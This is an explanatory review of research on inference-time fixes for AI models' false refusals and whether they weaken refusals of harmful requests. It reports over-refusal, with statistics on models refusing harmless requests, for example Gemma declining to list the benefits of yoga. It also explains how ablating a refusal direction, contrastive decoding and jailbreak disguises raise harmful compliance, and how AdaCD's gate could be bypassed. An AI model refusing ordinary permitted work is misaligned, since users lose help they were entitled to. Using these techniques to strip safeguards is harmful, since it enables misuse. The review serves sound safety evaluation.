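# Do inference-time fixes for false refusals weaken refusals of harmful requests?

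## How false refusals are reduced and how side effects are measured

Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the models then tend to refuse some harmless ones too. For example, a model that refuses "How can I kill a person?" may also refuse "How can I kill a Python process?", which only asks how to stop a running program. A refusal of a harmless request is a false refusal, also called over-refusal or exaggerated safety. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one in wording or topic is a pseudo-harmful request.

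Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and gave them to Llama 2, Meta's chat model of that year. It refused 38% outright and another 21.6% in part. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during safety training, so the word alone could trigger a refusal. Later work supports this. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, had models classify sentences as safe or unsafe and computed how much single words contributed to the classification. A word such as "kill" contributed about as much in a harmless sentence as in a harmful one. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect on refusals directly in eight newer open models. Adding one harm-related but irrelevant word to requests that the models otherwise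 answered raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing one ordinary word in a falsely refused request with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points.

Developers can reduce false refusals by retraining a model. They can also use an inference-time fix, which leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) alone and changes the prompt, the output probabilities or the internal activations while the model runs. Such a fix is inexpensive and reversible, and a developer can set it differently for each product, but it might make the model less likely to refuse requests in general, including harmful ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models, most of them now superseded, and found that models that refused toxic prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The rank correlation was 0.89,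 where 1 would mean an identical order. Because the models were trained differently, this correlation does not establish what happens when a developer makes a single model refuse less. There are also exceptions to the pattern. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-4 in 2023 fully refused only 6.4% of the harmless requests and fully complied with just one of the 200 harmful ones.

### Prompts, output probabilities and activations

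*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts inference-time fixes by where they act. The simplest fixes change the prompt. Most chat models read a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text, and its wording affects the refusal rate considerably. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's original system prompt, which stressed safety, the share of harmless requests that the model refused outright fell from 38% to 14%. Other prompt fixes add examples of borderline requests with helpful answers. Prompt fixes don't require access to the model's internals, so customers of closed models can use them too.

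Decoding fixes act on the output. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule then picks one. The fix changes these probabilities before the pick, so that an opening like "Sorry" becomes less likely relative to one like "Sure". Self-CD, by Shi and colleagues, compares the model's output with and without a system prompt that stresses safety to find which tokens to make less likely. The first few tokens matter most because a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse.

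Activation fixes change the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text between the prompt and the output, either by adding something to them or by removing something from them. This requires access to the model while it computes, which outsiders have only for models with published weights.

Any of these fixes can include a gate, a check that determines for each request or token whether to loosen or tighten refusal. Without a gate, a fix makes the same adjustment for the question about the Python process and the question about murder.

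### Steering vectors and the refusal direction

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own activation, a list of numbers that can be read as a point in a high-dimensional space. Researchers widely assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space. If so, moving an activation along the right direction should change the behaviour tied to that concept. A steering vector is a direction added to or removed from activations for this purpose.

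The common recipe for finding one is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation h at the same layer and token position each time, and subtract the averages:

v = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

The vector v points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. There are two standard ways of using it. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount,

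h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. With this v, a positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative α away from it. Ablation subtracts from h its projection on v, that is, whatever part of h lies along that direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u is v scaled to length 1

Addition and ablation differ in a way that matters for safety, as a made-up two-dimensional example shows. Suppose v is (1, 0) and two requests have the activations (3, 2) and (1, 2). Addition with α = −1 moves them to (2, 2) and (0, 2), which keeps the difference between them. Ablation moves both to (0, 2), which removes any information about the requests that the model could have drawn from their positions along v.

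In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied both operations to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate vector at every layer and at several positions after the instruction. For each model, they kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when ablated and on when added, with little other change in behaviour. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the vector at every layer and position reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be harmful. The vector became known as the refusal direction.

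Arditi and colleagues measured the effect of removal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model produces the harmful content requested. They used a form of removal that is mathematically equivalent to ablation, and it raised the rate from 7% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B, an Alibaba model. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rate rose from 0% to 22.6% with the default system prompt and was 79.9% without that prompt.

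The refusal direction is an imprecise tool for a developer who only wants fewer false refusals. Arditi and colleagues found it by contrasting harmful instructions with ordinary harmless ones, which doesn't separate wanted refusals from false ones. Accounts of refusal have also grown more complicated since 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite later ones that describe it as affine (measured from a reference point other than zero), spread over several directions, or conditional. It is probably best to treat the single direction as a good first approximation.

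### Testing the same model on three kinds of request

A paired evaluation tests the same model with and without the fix, on both harmless and harmful requests. Results on the harmless requests alone are weak evidence, because a fix that made the model answer everything would get a perfect score on them.

The harmful half needs both plain and disguised requests. A plain request openly asks for harmful content. A disguised request, called a jailbreak attempt, rewords the plain one or wraps it in other text to keep the model from refusing. Disguised requests are the closer test of misuse because people who seriously want harmful content have good reason to try them after a plain request fails. A fix that does well on plain requests can still do badly on disguised ones.

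Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, turned this into a framework. For any measure m they report the change

Δ = m(model with the fix) − m(model without it)

on pseudo-harmful requests, on plain harmful requests and on harmful requests combined with jailbreaks. They add checks of fluency, general knowledge and arithmetic, to catch a fix that damages the model across the board. Those last checks were already fairly common. But of the twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé tabulate, none had tested whether refusals held up under jailbreaks, and only two had looked at closely related behaviour at all. The omission is not peculiar to steering. The decoding study by Qi and colleagues covers pseudo-harmful requests, plain harmful requests and general usefulness, and there is no set of disguised requests among its listed evaluations.

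### The benchmarks

XSTest, a collection by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 harmless and 200 harmful questions, each a single English sentence. The harmless ones come in ten types of 25, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about historical events. The researchers wrote the harmful ones by making the smallest edit that turned a safe question into a clearly unsafe one. XSTest has since become easy. Cui and colleagues note that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, could already answer nearly all the harmless questions properly.

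Shi and colleagues built OKTest by having GPT-4 write harmless questions using a list of more than a thousand sensitive words, then checking the questions by hand. It has 300 test questions and 50 held-out ones. Both sets consist largely of innocent sentences that contain alarming words.

OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 pseudo-harmful prompts in ten categories such as violence, privacy and hate. Cui and colleagues had one language model write harmful prompts and turn each into five borderline but harmless ones, then had three other models vote on whether the results were safe. The benchmark includes about 1,000 hard prompts, which at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything. They estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are toxic, assuming a tenth were toxic beforehand. The share may well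 be higher among the hard prompts, because these were chosen for being refused by several models, and some of those refusals will have been right.

An, Zhu and colleagues introduced PHTest in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (2024). They used a search procedure to find fluent prompts that three open models tended to refuse, then labelled the prompts by hand and discarded the harmful ones. Of the remaining 3,260, 2,069 are labelled harmless and 1,191 "controversial", either because people disagree about what counts as harm or because the user may well have harmful intentions. They consider refusing a harmless prompt a bug, but think refusing a controversial one reflects the developer's preferences.

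PHTest labels controversial prompts separately from harmless ones, which changes how models compare. On XSTest, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet looked no better than the older Claude 2.1. On PHTest, the refusal rate fell from 70% for Claude 2.1 to 34% for Claude 3 Sonnet on harmless prompts, with a smaller drop from 87% to 62% on controversial ones. Inference-time fixes should also be tested on the two groups separately, because a drop in refusals that is mostly on controversial prompts is not clearly an improvement.

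Three other collections supply the harmful requests. AdvBench is a set of harmful instructions, of which *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses 520. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, which are undisguised unless someone adds a jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé combined 100 harmful queries with 25 known jailbreak prompts to make 2,500 disguised test cases. HarmBench, a standardised set-up for comparing attacks, pairs a list of harmful behaviours with a classifier that detects whether an attack has succeeded. Arditi and colleagues used the 159 "standard" behaviours in its test set.

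### Why a refusal rate and a harmfulness score can disagree

Every percentage in this field depends on a judge, the classifier or model that labels each response as a refusal or as harmful. The crudest judge searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used this method but noted that it does not measure whether a reply is coherent or harmful, so they added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content.

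The two scores measure different things. A reply with no apology may still be a ramble or a string of harmless generalities, so the refusal rate can fall without anyone obtaining harmful content. A phrase search can also mistake harmful compliance, meaning an answer with the harmful content that the request asked for, for a refusal if the reply opens with an apology. Röttger and colleagues call such mixed replies partial refusals and count them separately.

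Methods that measure the same thing can still give very different results. Röttger and colleagues labelled all their responses by hand, then again with a phrase search and with GPT-4. For Llama 2 on the harmless requests, full and partial refusals together came to 59.6% by hand, 48.4% by phrase search and 36% by GPT-4. For an early version of Mistral 7B on the harmful requests, the three figures were 36%, 7.5% and 27.5%. The phrase search mistakenly counted one reply as a refusal because it began by saying sorry about the user's dead hamster. The ranking of the models was much the same under each method.

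But differences of 10 or 20 points are as large as many of the improvements that researchers report for their fixes. A before-and-after comparison must therefore use the same judge throughout, and percentages from two papers with different judges are hard to compare. Even with the same judge, a phrase search may show a change in behaviour when the fix has changed only the wording of the model's refusals.

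### How near-perfect refusal can hide a loss

Even when the judge is accurate, plain harmful requests pose a separate problem because current models refuse nearly all of them. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the three unmodified models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, refused between 99.3% and 99.7% on average. When refusal rates start this high, a model's tendency to refuse can weaken considerably before the rate falls much.

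As an invented example, suppose a model gives every request a harm score and refuses whenever the score exceeds 1.5. Within each kind of request, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 for pseudo-harmful requests, 2 for disguised harmful requests and 4 for plain harmful requests. Disguised requests score lower than plain ones because the disguise makes them look less harmful. A fix then raises the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5.

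| Kind of request | Mean harm score | Refused at threshold 1.5 | Refused at threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmful | 1 | 31% | 7% |
| Disguised harmful | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| Plain harmful | 4 | 99% | 93% |

Each percentage is the share of the bell curve above the threshold. For disguised requests, the old threshold is half a standard deviation below the mean, so 69% of the curve lies above it. The new threshold is half a standard deviation above the mean, so 31% lies above it. The threshold moves by the same amount for all requests, but the share of requests that score between 1.5 and 2.5 varies by type and is small for plain harmful ones.

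The refusal rate for disguised requests drops by 38 points. A developer who tested only the first and last rows would miss this and think the fix nearly safe, because false refusals fall by 24 points and refusals of plain harmful requests by only 6. The 6-point drop is also less reassuring than it seems, because the share of plain harmful requests that the model answers rises elevenfold, from 0.6% to 6.7%. If the mean for plain requests were 5, their refusal rate would fall only from 99.98% to 99.4%, and a test with 100 prompts would probably show at most one extra answer.

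Real models need not keep a single harm score, and the means above are chosen for convenience, but harmless and harmful requests do overlap in practice. An and colleagues tried to separate the harmless from the harmful prompts of XSTest using only the likelihood a Llama 2 model assigned to a stock refusal. A randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one in about 79% of pairs. The corresponding figure in the example, comparing plain harmful requests with pseudo-harmful ones, is 98%, so the example if anything understates the overlap. The pattern in the table also occurs in practice. Goyal and Daumé found that steering left refusals of plain harmful requests largely intact but lowered resistance to jailbreaks.

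A fix that lowered the scores of pseudo-harmful requests by 1 and left all other scores alone would cut false refusals from 31% to 7%, just as raising the threshold does. Refusals of disguised and plain harmful requests, however, would stay at 69% and 99%. The two fixes would score the same on a benchmark of pseudo-harmful requests. Gates and more selective steering vectors are attempts to lower only the scores of pseudo-harmful requests.

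## System prompts and contrastive decoding: Self-CD and AdaCD

A system prompt puts the same instructions before every request, so changing it tends to move refusals of harmless and harmful requests in the same direction, though by amounts that depend on the model. Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral 7B with and without a system prompt that stresses safety. When they removed the prompt from Llama 2, full and partial refusals of harmless requests fell by about half. On the 200 harmful requests, partial refusals rose from one to five, but the model never complied fully. Without the prompt, Mistral 7B, which its developer describes as intentionally unmoderated, refused 1.6% of the harmless requests at least in part and complied fully with 64% of the harmful ones. With the prompt, those figures were 18.8% and 3.5%.

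Removing the system prompt barely weakened Llama 2's refusals of harmful requests but would greatly weaken Mistral's, presumably because Llama 2 had learned to refuse in training and Mistral mostly had not. Even on Llama 2, a prompt that looks redundant on plain requests can still protect the model under attack. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the 7-billion-parameter version, it complied with far more harmful requests without its system prompt than with it, though their attack changes the model's activations and leaves the requests undisguised.

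Other prompt wordings seem to reduce false refusals little more than simply dropping the emphasis on safety does. Shi and colleagues tried several on eight models, most of them from 2023. On the harmless half of XSTest, the models refused 37% of requests on average with a safety prompt, 21% with no system prompt and 20% with a prompt that put helpfulness first. Asking the models to think step by step also gave 20%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a similar result for the step-by-step cue on four newly safety-tuned model families, where changes in false refusals were small and mixed and harmful compliance stayed low overall.

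### Prompt fixes that target single requests

A user can also respond to a false refusal by changing the request. Ray and Bhalani (2024), in *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, tried asking again with a short clarification, adding context, and showing the model examples of good answers. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions fell from 25.3% to 1.8% when they used the strategies that worked best for each of four models. These figures compare a first attempt with follow-ups that the researchers tailored to the refusal, so they probably overstate the benefit. Ray and Bhalani didn't measure how often the models complied with harmful requests, but they mention a few harmful XSTest questions on which the strategies led to full or partial compliance. A model usually can't verify the context that a user supplies, and the researchers themselves use the word "jailbreak" for what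 their strategies do.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested three fixes on four Llama models, using a benchmark they wrote of 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts. They used SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output, to find the word that triggered a refusal. The first fix adds an instruction to ignore that word, and the second has a language model rephrase the request. The third, attention steering, reduces the word's weight in the model's computations and slightly suppresses some output scores. The table gives the average over the four models.

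| Fix | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 50.3% |
| Instruction to ignore the word | 93.0% | 52.6% |
| Rephrasing | 97.7% | 53.3% |
| Attention steering | 95.7% | 61.0% |

Rephrasing had the best tradeoff, raising compliance with harmless requests by 7.5 points and with harmful ones by 3. The instruction to ignore a word raised both by about the same amount, and attention steering raised compliance with harmful requests twice as much as with harmless ones. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all twelve combinations of model and fix. This supports the warning in Yuan and colleagues' introduction that the fixes may weaken safety protections, although their abstract describes the fixes as maintaining robust protections.

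The absolute rates in the table are less credible than the changes in them. The unmodified 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reportedly answered 39% of the harmful prompts. Röttger and colleagues, however, labelled responses by hand and found that the largest Llama 2 never fully complied with any of their harmful prompts. Some of the new harmful prompts may be ambiguous, or the judge may have counted evasive replies as compliance. Yuan and colleagues also note that their benchmark does not cover adversarial prompts.

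### Self-CD: subtracting the effect of a safety prompt

In January 2024, Shi and colleagues turned the effect of a safety prompt into a decoding fix, Self-CD (self-contrastive decoding). To choose each token, the model runs twice on the same request and the same reply so far, once with a safety system prompt and once without. Each run gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which the model would normally convert into a probability. Call the score with the prompt z and the score without it z₀. Self-CD takes the difference and subtracts a multiple of it:

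Δ = z − z₀

new score = z − αΔ

The safety prompt raises the scores of tokens such as "Sorry", so their Δ is positive and the subtraction lowers those scores. The prompt tends to lower the scores of tokens such as "Sure" or leave them unchanged. The multiplier α sets the strength of the fix, and Shi and colleagues recommend 2.5.

The formula can be rearranged as z₀ − (α − 1)(z − z₀). At α = 1 the second term is zero, so Self-CD gives the same scores as the model without its safety prompt. This matches the published refusal rates, which equal the rates without the prompt for all four models tested at α = 1. At α = 2.5, Self-CD removes the prompt's effect on the scores and then subtracts another 1.5 times that effect.

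In an invented example, "Sorry" scores 4 with the safety prompt and 3 without it, while "Sure" scores 1 with it and 2 without it. The model refuses either way. Self-CD gives "Sorry" a score of 4 − 2.5 × 1 = 1.5 and "Sure" a score of 1 − 2.5 × (−1) = 3.5, so the model complies. The lead of "Sorry" over "Sure" has fallen by 5 points, from 3 to −2. If the safety prompt has the same effect on the scores for a harmful request, the lead of "Sorry" also falls by 5 there. A lead of 8 becomes 3, and the model still refuses. A lead of 4 becomes −1, and the model complies with a harmful request that it would have refused with or without the safety prompt. Like raising the threshold for refusal, Self-CD mostly preserves refusals where the lead was large.

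Shi and colleagues report that Self-CD cut refusals of harmless requests by 20% on average with "almost no impact on safety". Averaged over the eight models, refusals fell from 37% to 5% on XSTest and from 28% to 7% on OKTest. But the starting rates were measured with a safety prompt. Removing that prompt, without Self-CD, lowered the rates to 21% and 14%, which accounts for half of the improvement on XSTest and almost two thirds on OKTest.

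The evidence for the safety claim is weaker. For four models, Shi and colleagues compared replies with and without Self-CD on the harmful half of XSTest and on I-CoNa, another set of hazardous questions, and counted which reply won. The two versions won nearly equally often. But a win rate only compares replies and doesn't measure how many harmful requests the model answers. The requests also had no jailbreaks added to them.

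### The 2026 comparison on three newer models

Qi and colleagues introduced AdaCD (adaptive contrastive decoding), a successor to Self-CD, in an April 2026 paper. They tested it on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B alongside Self-CD, a prompt fix from Ray and Bhalani, and single vector ablation, which removes one precomputed direction from the model's activations. The default is the model with no system prompt, a stricter starting point than the safety-prompted models of 2024. They used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to judge the replies.

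The table shows false refusal rates averaged over XSTest, OR-Bench and OKTest, and refusal rates for harmful requests averaged over XSTest, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The last column gives the number of harmful requests the model did not refuse, calculated from the published percentages, out of 820 (200 from XSTest, 520 from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench).

| Model | Fix | False refusals | Harmful requests refused | JailbreakBench requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
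|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 32.6% | 99.3% | 99% | 7 |
| Llama 3 | Prompt | 46.4% | 98.7% | 99% | 13 |
| Llama 3 | Self-CD | 19.9% | 91.5% | 85% | 63 |
| Llama 3 | Single vector ablation | 21.8% | 96.3% | 95% | 30 |
| Llama 3 | AdaCD | 16.6% | 99.1% | 100% | 14 |
| Gemma 2 | None | 41.2% | 99.7% | 100% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 | Prompt | 39.9% | 99.2% | 99% | 6 |
| Gemma 2 | Self-CD | 36.5% | 94.5% | 90% | 40 |
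| Gemma 2 | Single vector ablation | 34.9% | 97.2% | 95% | 21 |
| Gemma 2 | AdaCD | 33.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 2 |
| Qwen3 | None | 14.8% | 99.4% | 99% | 3 |
| Qwen3 | Prompt | 22.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 5 |
| Qwen3 | Self-CD | 8.7% | 93.4% | 88% | 48 |
| Qwen3 | Single vector ablation | 10.8% | 98.0% | 97% | 17 |
| Qwen3 | AdaCD | 7.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 5 |

Self-CD weakened refusals of harmful requests. On Llama 3, it cut false refusals from 32.6% to 19.9%, but the number of harmful requests the model didn't refuse rose from 7 to 63. Across all three models, that number rose from 13 to 151. Refusals fell least on the harmful half of XSTest, by 0.5 to 2 points, compared with 10 to 14 points on JailbreakBench. This partly explains the reassuring result that Shi and colleagues reported in 2024, since XSTest was one of the two sets they used.

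The 151 unrefused requests may not all be cases of harmful compliance, because some of the replies may have been too poor to help anyone. Self-CD made answers to ordinary requests worse, and GPT-4's average rating of their helpfulness fell from 4.75 to 3.63. Qi and colleagues found that contrastive decoding can produce ungrammatical text unless a filter excludes very unlikely tokens, and they name this as a drawback of the original Self-CD.

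The prompt fix raised false refusals on Llama 3 and Qwen3 and lowered them only slightly on Gemma 2. Most of the rise came from OR-Bench, where Llama 3's refusal rate on harmless prompts went from 67% to 93%. That is far above the 1.8% in the original study, but the two tests differ. Ray and Bhalani kept each model's standard system prompt and tailored their messages to the model, while Qi and colleagues describe their version as a system prompt taken from that work. The rerun is better evidence of how badly a fixed prompt can transfer to new models than of how well the interactive strategies work.

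### How AdaCD decides whether to add or subtract

AdaCD keeps the contrast between two runs and adds a gate. It also replaces the ordinary safety prompt with an extreme one, "Please refuse to answer me!", so that the runs differ more purely in refusal. The extreme prompt worked better in Qi and colleagues' tests on Qwen3. With a prompt that put helpfulness over safety, false refusals averaged 13.2% and refusals of harmful requests 98.3%. With the extreme prompt, the figures were 7.9% and 99.7%.

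For each of the first ten tokens of a reply, AdaCD works as follows:

1. The model runs with the extreme prompt and without it. The difference between the two sets of scores, converted into probabilities, gives the refusal distribution, which is highest for tokens that the prompt favours most.
2. AdaCD finds the most likely token under the extreme prompt and looks up its rank in the run without the prompt. The agreement ratio is 1 divided by that rank.
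3. A confidence test compares the top probabilities in the two runs. The one without the prompt must be at least 0.9 times the one with it.
4. If the agreement ratio is also at least 0.9, AdaCD adds 4.5 times the refusal distribution to the probabilities under the extreme prompt. Otherwise it subtracts the same amount.

The agreement ratio can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a threshold of 0.9 requires both runs to have the same top token. AdaCD strengthens refusal only if the model would start its reply the same way, and with nearly the same confidence, with or without a prompt telling it to refuse. A filter also removes any token whose probability without that prompt is below 1% of the top token's.

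Qi and colleagues illustrate the subtraction with a question to Qwen3 about killing someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Without the subtraction, the model's most likely first token was "I", at 61%, and the reply was an apology. The subtraction raised the probability of "Kill" as the first token from 0.9% to 90%, and the reply explained how to play.

An ablation, in which the researchers switched off the gate, shows how much it contributes. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

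| Version | False refusals | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Always add | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtract | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| AdaCD's gate | 19.2% | 99.6% |

With the gate, false refusals fall by 4.3 points less than with constant subtraction, but the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse drops from 2.5% to about 0.5%. That is a good trade. However, the gate explains only part of AdaCD's advantage over its predecessor, Self-CD, which averaged 21.7% false refusals and 93.1% refusals of harmful requests on the same models. Constant subtraction with AdaCD's other settings beats Self-CD on both measures and accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on harmful requests. The rest of the design, including the extreme prompt, the filter and perhaps the limit of ten tokens, seems to matter more than the gate. The limit also saves time. AdaCD adds 2 to 5% to the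 time per token, while Self-CD roughly doubles it because the model runs twice throughout.

Qi and colleagues say the gate works because the two runs differ substantially on falsely refused requests and agree on malicious ones, but their tests of its two parts suggest that it also depends on the confidence test. With the agreement ratio alone, false refusals on OR-Bench were almost as frequent as under the default, at 65% against 67% for Llama 3 and 78.5% against 78.7% for Gemma 2. So on many falsely refused requests the two runs must start with the same token, and only the confidence test distinguishes these requests from harmful ones. The gate measures how confident the model is in its refusal, which is only an indirect sign of harm. When a model is confident in a false refusal, AdaCD reinforces it, which may be why Gemma 2 still refused 63% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.

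### The claimed safety gain of 0.13 points

Qi and colleagues report in their abstract that AdaCD lowers false refusals by an average of 10.35 percentage points and raises refusals of malicious requests by an average of 0.13 points. The first figure matches their main results, but the second does not. In those results, the average refusal rate for malicious requests rises from 99.48% to 99.55%, a gain of 0.07 points.

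A single reply seems to explain the discrepancy. Unmodified Llama 3 refuses all 200 harmful XSTest questions in the main results, but 199 (99.5%) in an appendix table for the same setting. Using the appendix figure lowers the default average to 99.42% and produces a gain of 0.13.

Whether AdaCD appears to raise or lower the refusal rate also depends on how one averages the results. The published average gives the three benchmarks equal weight, although AdvBench is more than five times the size of JailbreakBench. AdaCD did slightly better on the smaller benchmarks and slightly worse on AdvBench, where the number of unrefused requests on Llama 3 rose from 6 to 14. If every request counts equally, AdaCD did slightly worse overall, since the three models failed to refuse 21 of 2,460 harmful requests with it and 13 without it. Neither difference means much, because changing the sampling temperature,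 which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, moved unmodified Llama 3's average between 99.1% and 99.7%. AdaCD seems to have left refusals of plain harmful requests about where they were, at a rate already so high that it left almost no room for the test to show an improvement.

The comparison with other methods also needs some caution. Qi and colleagues report that their threshold and multiplier values gave the best balance in experiments on Llama 3, which appear to use the same benchmarks as the comparison. They ran the competing methods with their recommended settings. This probably favours AdaCD but is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 21 and 151 unrefused requests.

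### Why disguised requests could defeat the gate

All of these harmful requests were plain, including those from JailbreakBench, so the results give no attack success rate for disguised requests.

AdaCD's gate could weaken refusals of harmful requests that are disguised. Suppose a disguise succeeds only partly, so that the model still refuses but with less confidence than under the extreme prompt. The confidence test then fails, and AdaCD subtracts the refusal distribution just as it would for the question about *Call of Duty*. A request that the unmodified model would have narrowly refused could then get an answer. The filter limits this effect because it leaves no other token to choose when the model is nearly certain of its refusal. AdaCD also can't do much additional damage on requests that the model already answers. Running the same three models on JailbreakBench with jailbreaks added,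 once with AdaCD and once without, would show how many disguised requests fall between those extremes.

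## Removing a false-refusal vector: single vector ablation

Single vector ablation changes the model's activations instead of its output probabilities. It has no gate, so it makes the same change for every request, and its safety depends on finding a direction that matters for false refusals and hardly at all for justified ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, look for this direction with the difference in means, which they compute twice at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction. One result is v from the standard recipe, harmful minus harmless, which they call the true-refusal vector. The other, the false-refusal vector, uses pseudo-harmful requests in place of harmful ones:

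w = (mean of h over pseudo-harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

Each mean comes from 128 requests, and the pseudo-harmful ones come from the hard part of OR-Bench. To make sure that the activations had something to do with refusal, they kept only harmful and pseudo-harmful requests with a positive refusal score:

refusal score = log(probability of a refusal token) − log(probability of any other token)

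The score depends only on the first token of the reply, where refusal tokens are words such as "Sorry" and "I". It is positive when refusal tokens have more than half of the total probability. Wang and colleagues then tested the candidate vectors on 32 further pseudo-harmful requests and picked the one whose ablation lowered the score most. To protect the model's general abilities, they discarded candidates that changed its first-token probabilities too much.

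Ablating w in this raw form was unsafe. The table shows the share of requests that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered after each operation.

| Vector removed | Harmful requests answered | OR-Bench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True-refusal vector v | 93.0% | 100% |
| False-refusal vector w | 46.1% | 100% |
| w made orthogonal to v | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Ablating the raw false-refusal vector removed nearly half of the justified refusals along with the false ones. Pseudo-harmful requests resemble harmful ones, so the difference between them and ordinary requests includes some of what makes a request look harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a similar overlap between a direction for refused harmless requests and one for refused harmful requests. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.39, where 1 means the directions are identical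 and 0 means they are perpendicular.

### Taking the overlap out

Wang and colleagues subtract from w some or all of the part that lies along v:

w′ = w − λ(w·u)u, where u is v scaled to length 1

At λ = 1 this is full orthogonalisation, and w′ is perpendicular to v. They then ablate the result:

h′ = h − (h·n)n, where n is w′ scaled to length 1

To see what full orthogonalisation protects, take the position of the new activation along the true-refusal direction:

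h′·u = h·u − (h·n)(n·u) = h·u

The last step holds because n and u are perpendicular, so n·u is 0. Ablation therefore doesn't change any request's position along v, and later layers can still use that position to trigger a refusal.

This guarantee is weaker in a real model than in the algebra. Wang and colleagues make each candidate perpendicular to the true-refusal vector from the same layer and position, but they ablate the chosen candidate at all layers and positions, and the true-refusal vector can point in a different direction elsewhere in the model. In Llama 3 8B, the most effective true-refusal vectors were at layer 13, while the most effective false-refusal vectors were mostly at layer 24 once λ reached 0.6. A false-refusal vector from layer 24 is not necessarily perpendicular to the true-refusal vector at layer 13.

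### Results on five models

The main experiment tests five chat models without a system prompt, before and after ablation of the orthogonalised vector. Each figure is the share of requests the model answered. The "Held-out harmful" column covers 128 requests from the same sources as the requests used to compute v. The XSTest column covers 66 harmless questions that Llama 2 7B was especially likely to refuse.

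| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | OKTest | JailbreakBench | Held-out harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 56.1% → 57.6% | 61% → 66% | 5% → 5% | 3.2% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 86.4% → 93.9% | 96% → 95% | 4% → 6% | 3.1% → 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 13.6% → 42.4% | 59% → 65% | 3% → 5% | 1.6% → 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 24.3% → 34.8% | 67% → 68% | 2% → 4% | 1.6% → 2.3% |
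| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 40.9% → 51.5% | 67% → 66% | 5% → 5% | 2.3% → 0.8% |

(The XSTest result for Llama 2 7B after ablation is 42.4% here but 57.6% elsewhere in the paper. The two add up to 100%, so one of them may be a refusal rate printed by mistake.)

The benefit is largest on OR-Bench, at 13 to 51 points, and Wang and colleagues also used OR-Bench requests to compute w. On OKTest, which they didn't use to compute w, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6. The vector seems to capture partly what makes these models refuse in general and partly what is specific to OR-Bench. Some of the gain on OR-Bench may also come from prompts the models should have refused.

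Wang and colleagues describe the effect on justified refusals as minimal. Their results work out to about 34 of 1,140 harmful requests answered before the ablation and 47 after, across both harmful sets and all five models. The whole increase comes from Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, where the total doubles from 13 to 26. In the other three models together, it stays at 21. Chance can strongly affect counts this small. If a model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so we can't tell from the JailbreakBench results whether a fix is harmless or doubles the rate. In the 2026 comparison by Qi and colleagues, which covered Llama 3 8B and two newer models, the method raised the number of plain harmful requests not refused from 13 to 68 out of 2,460.

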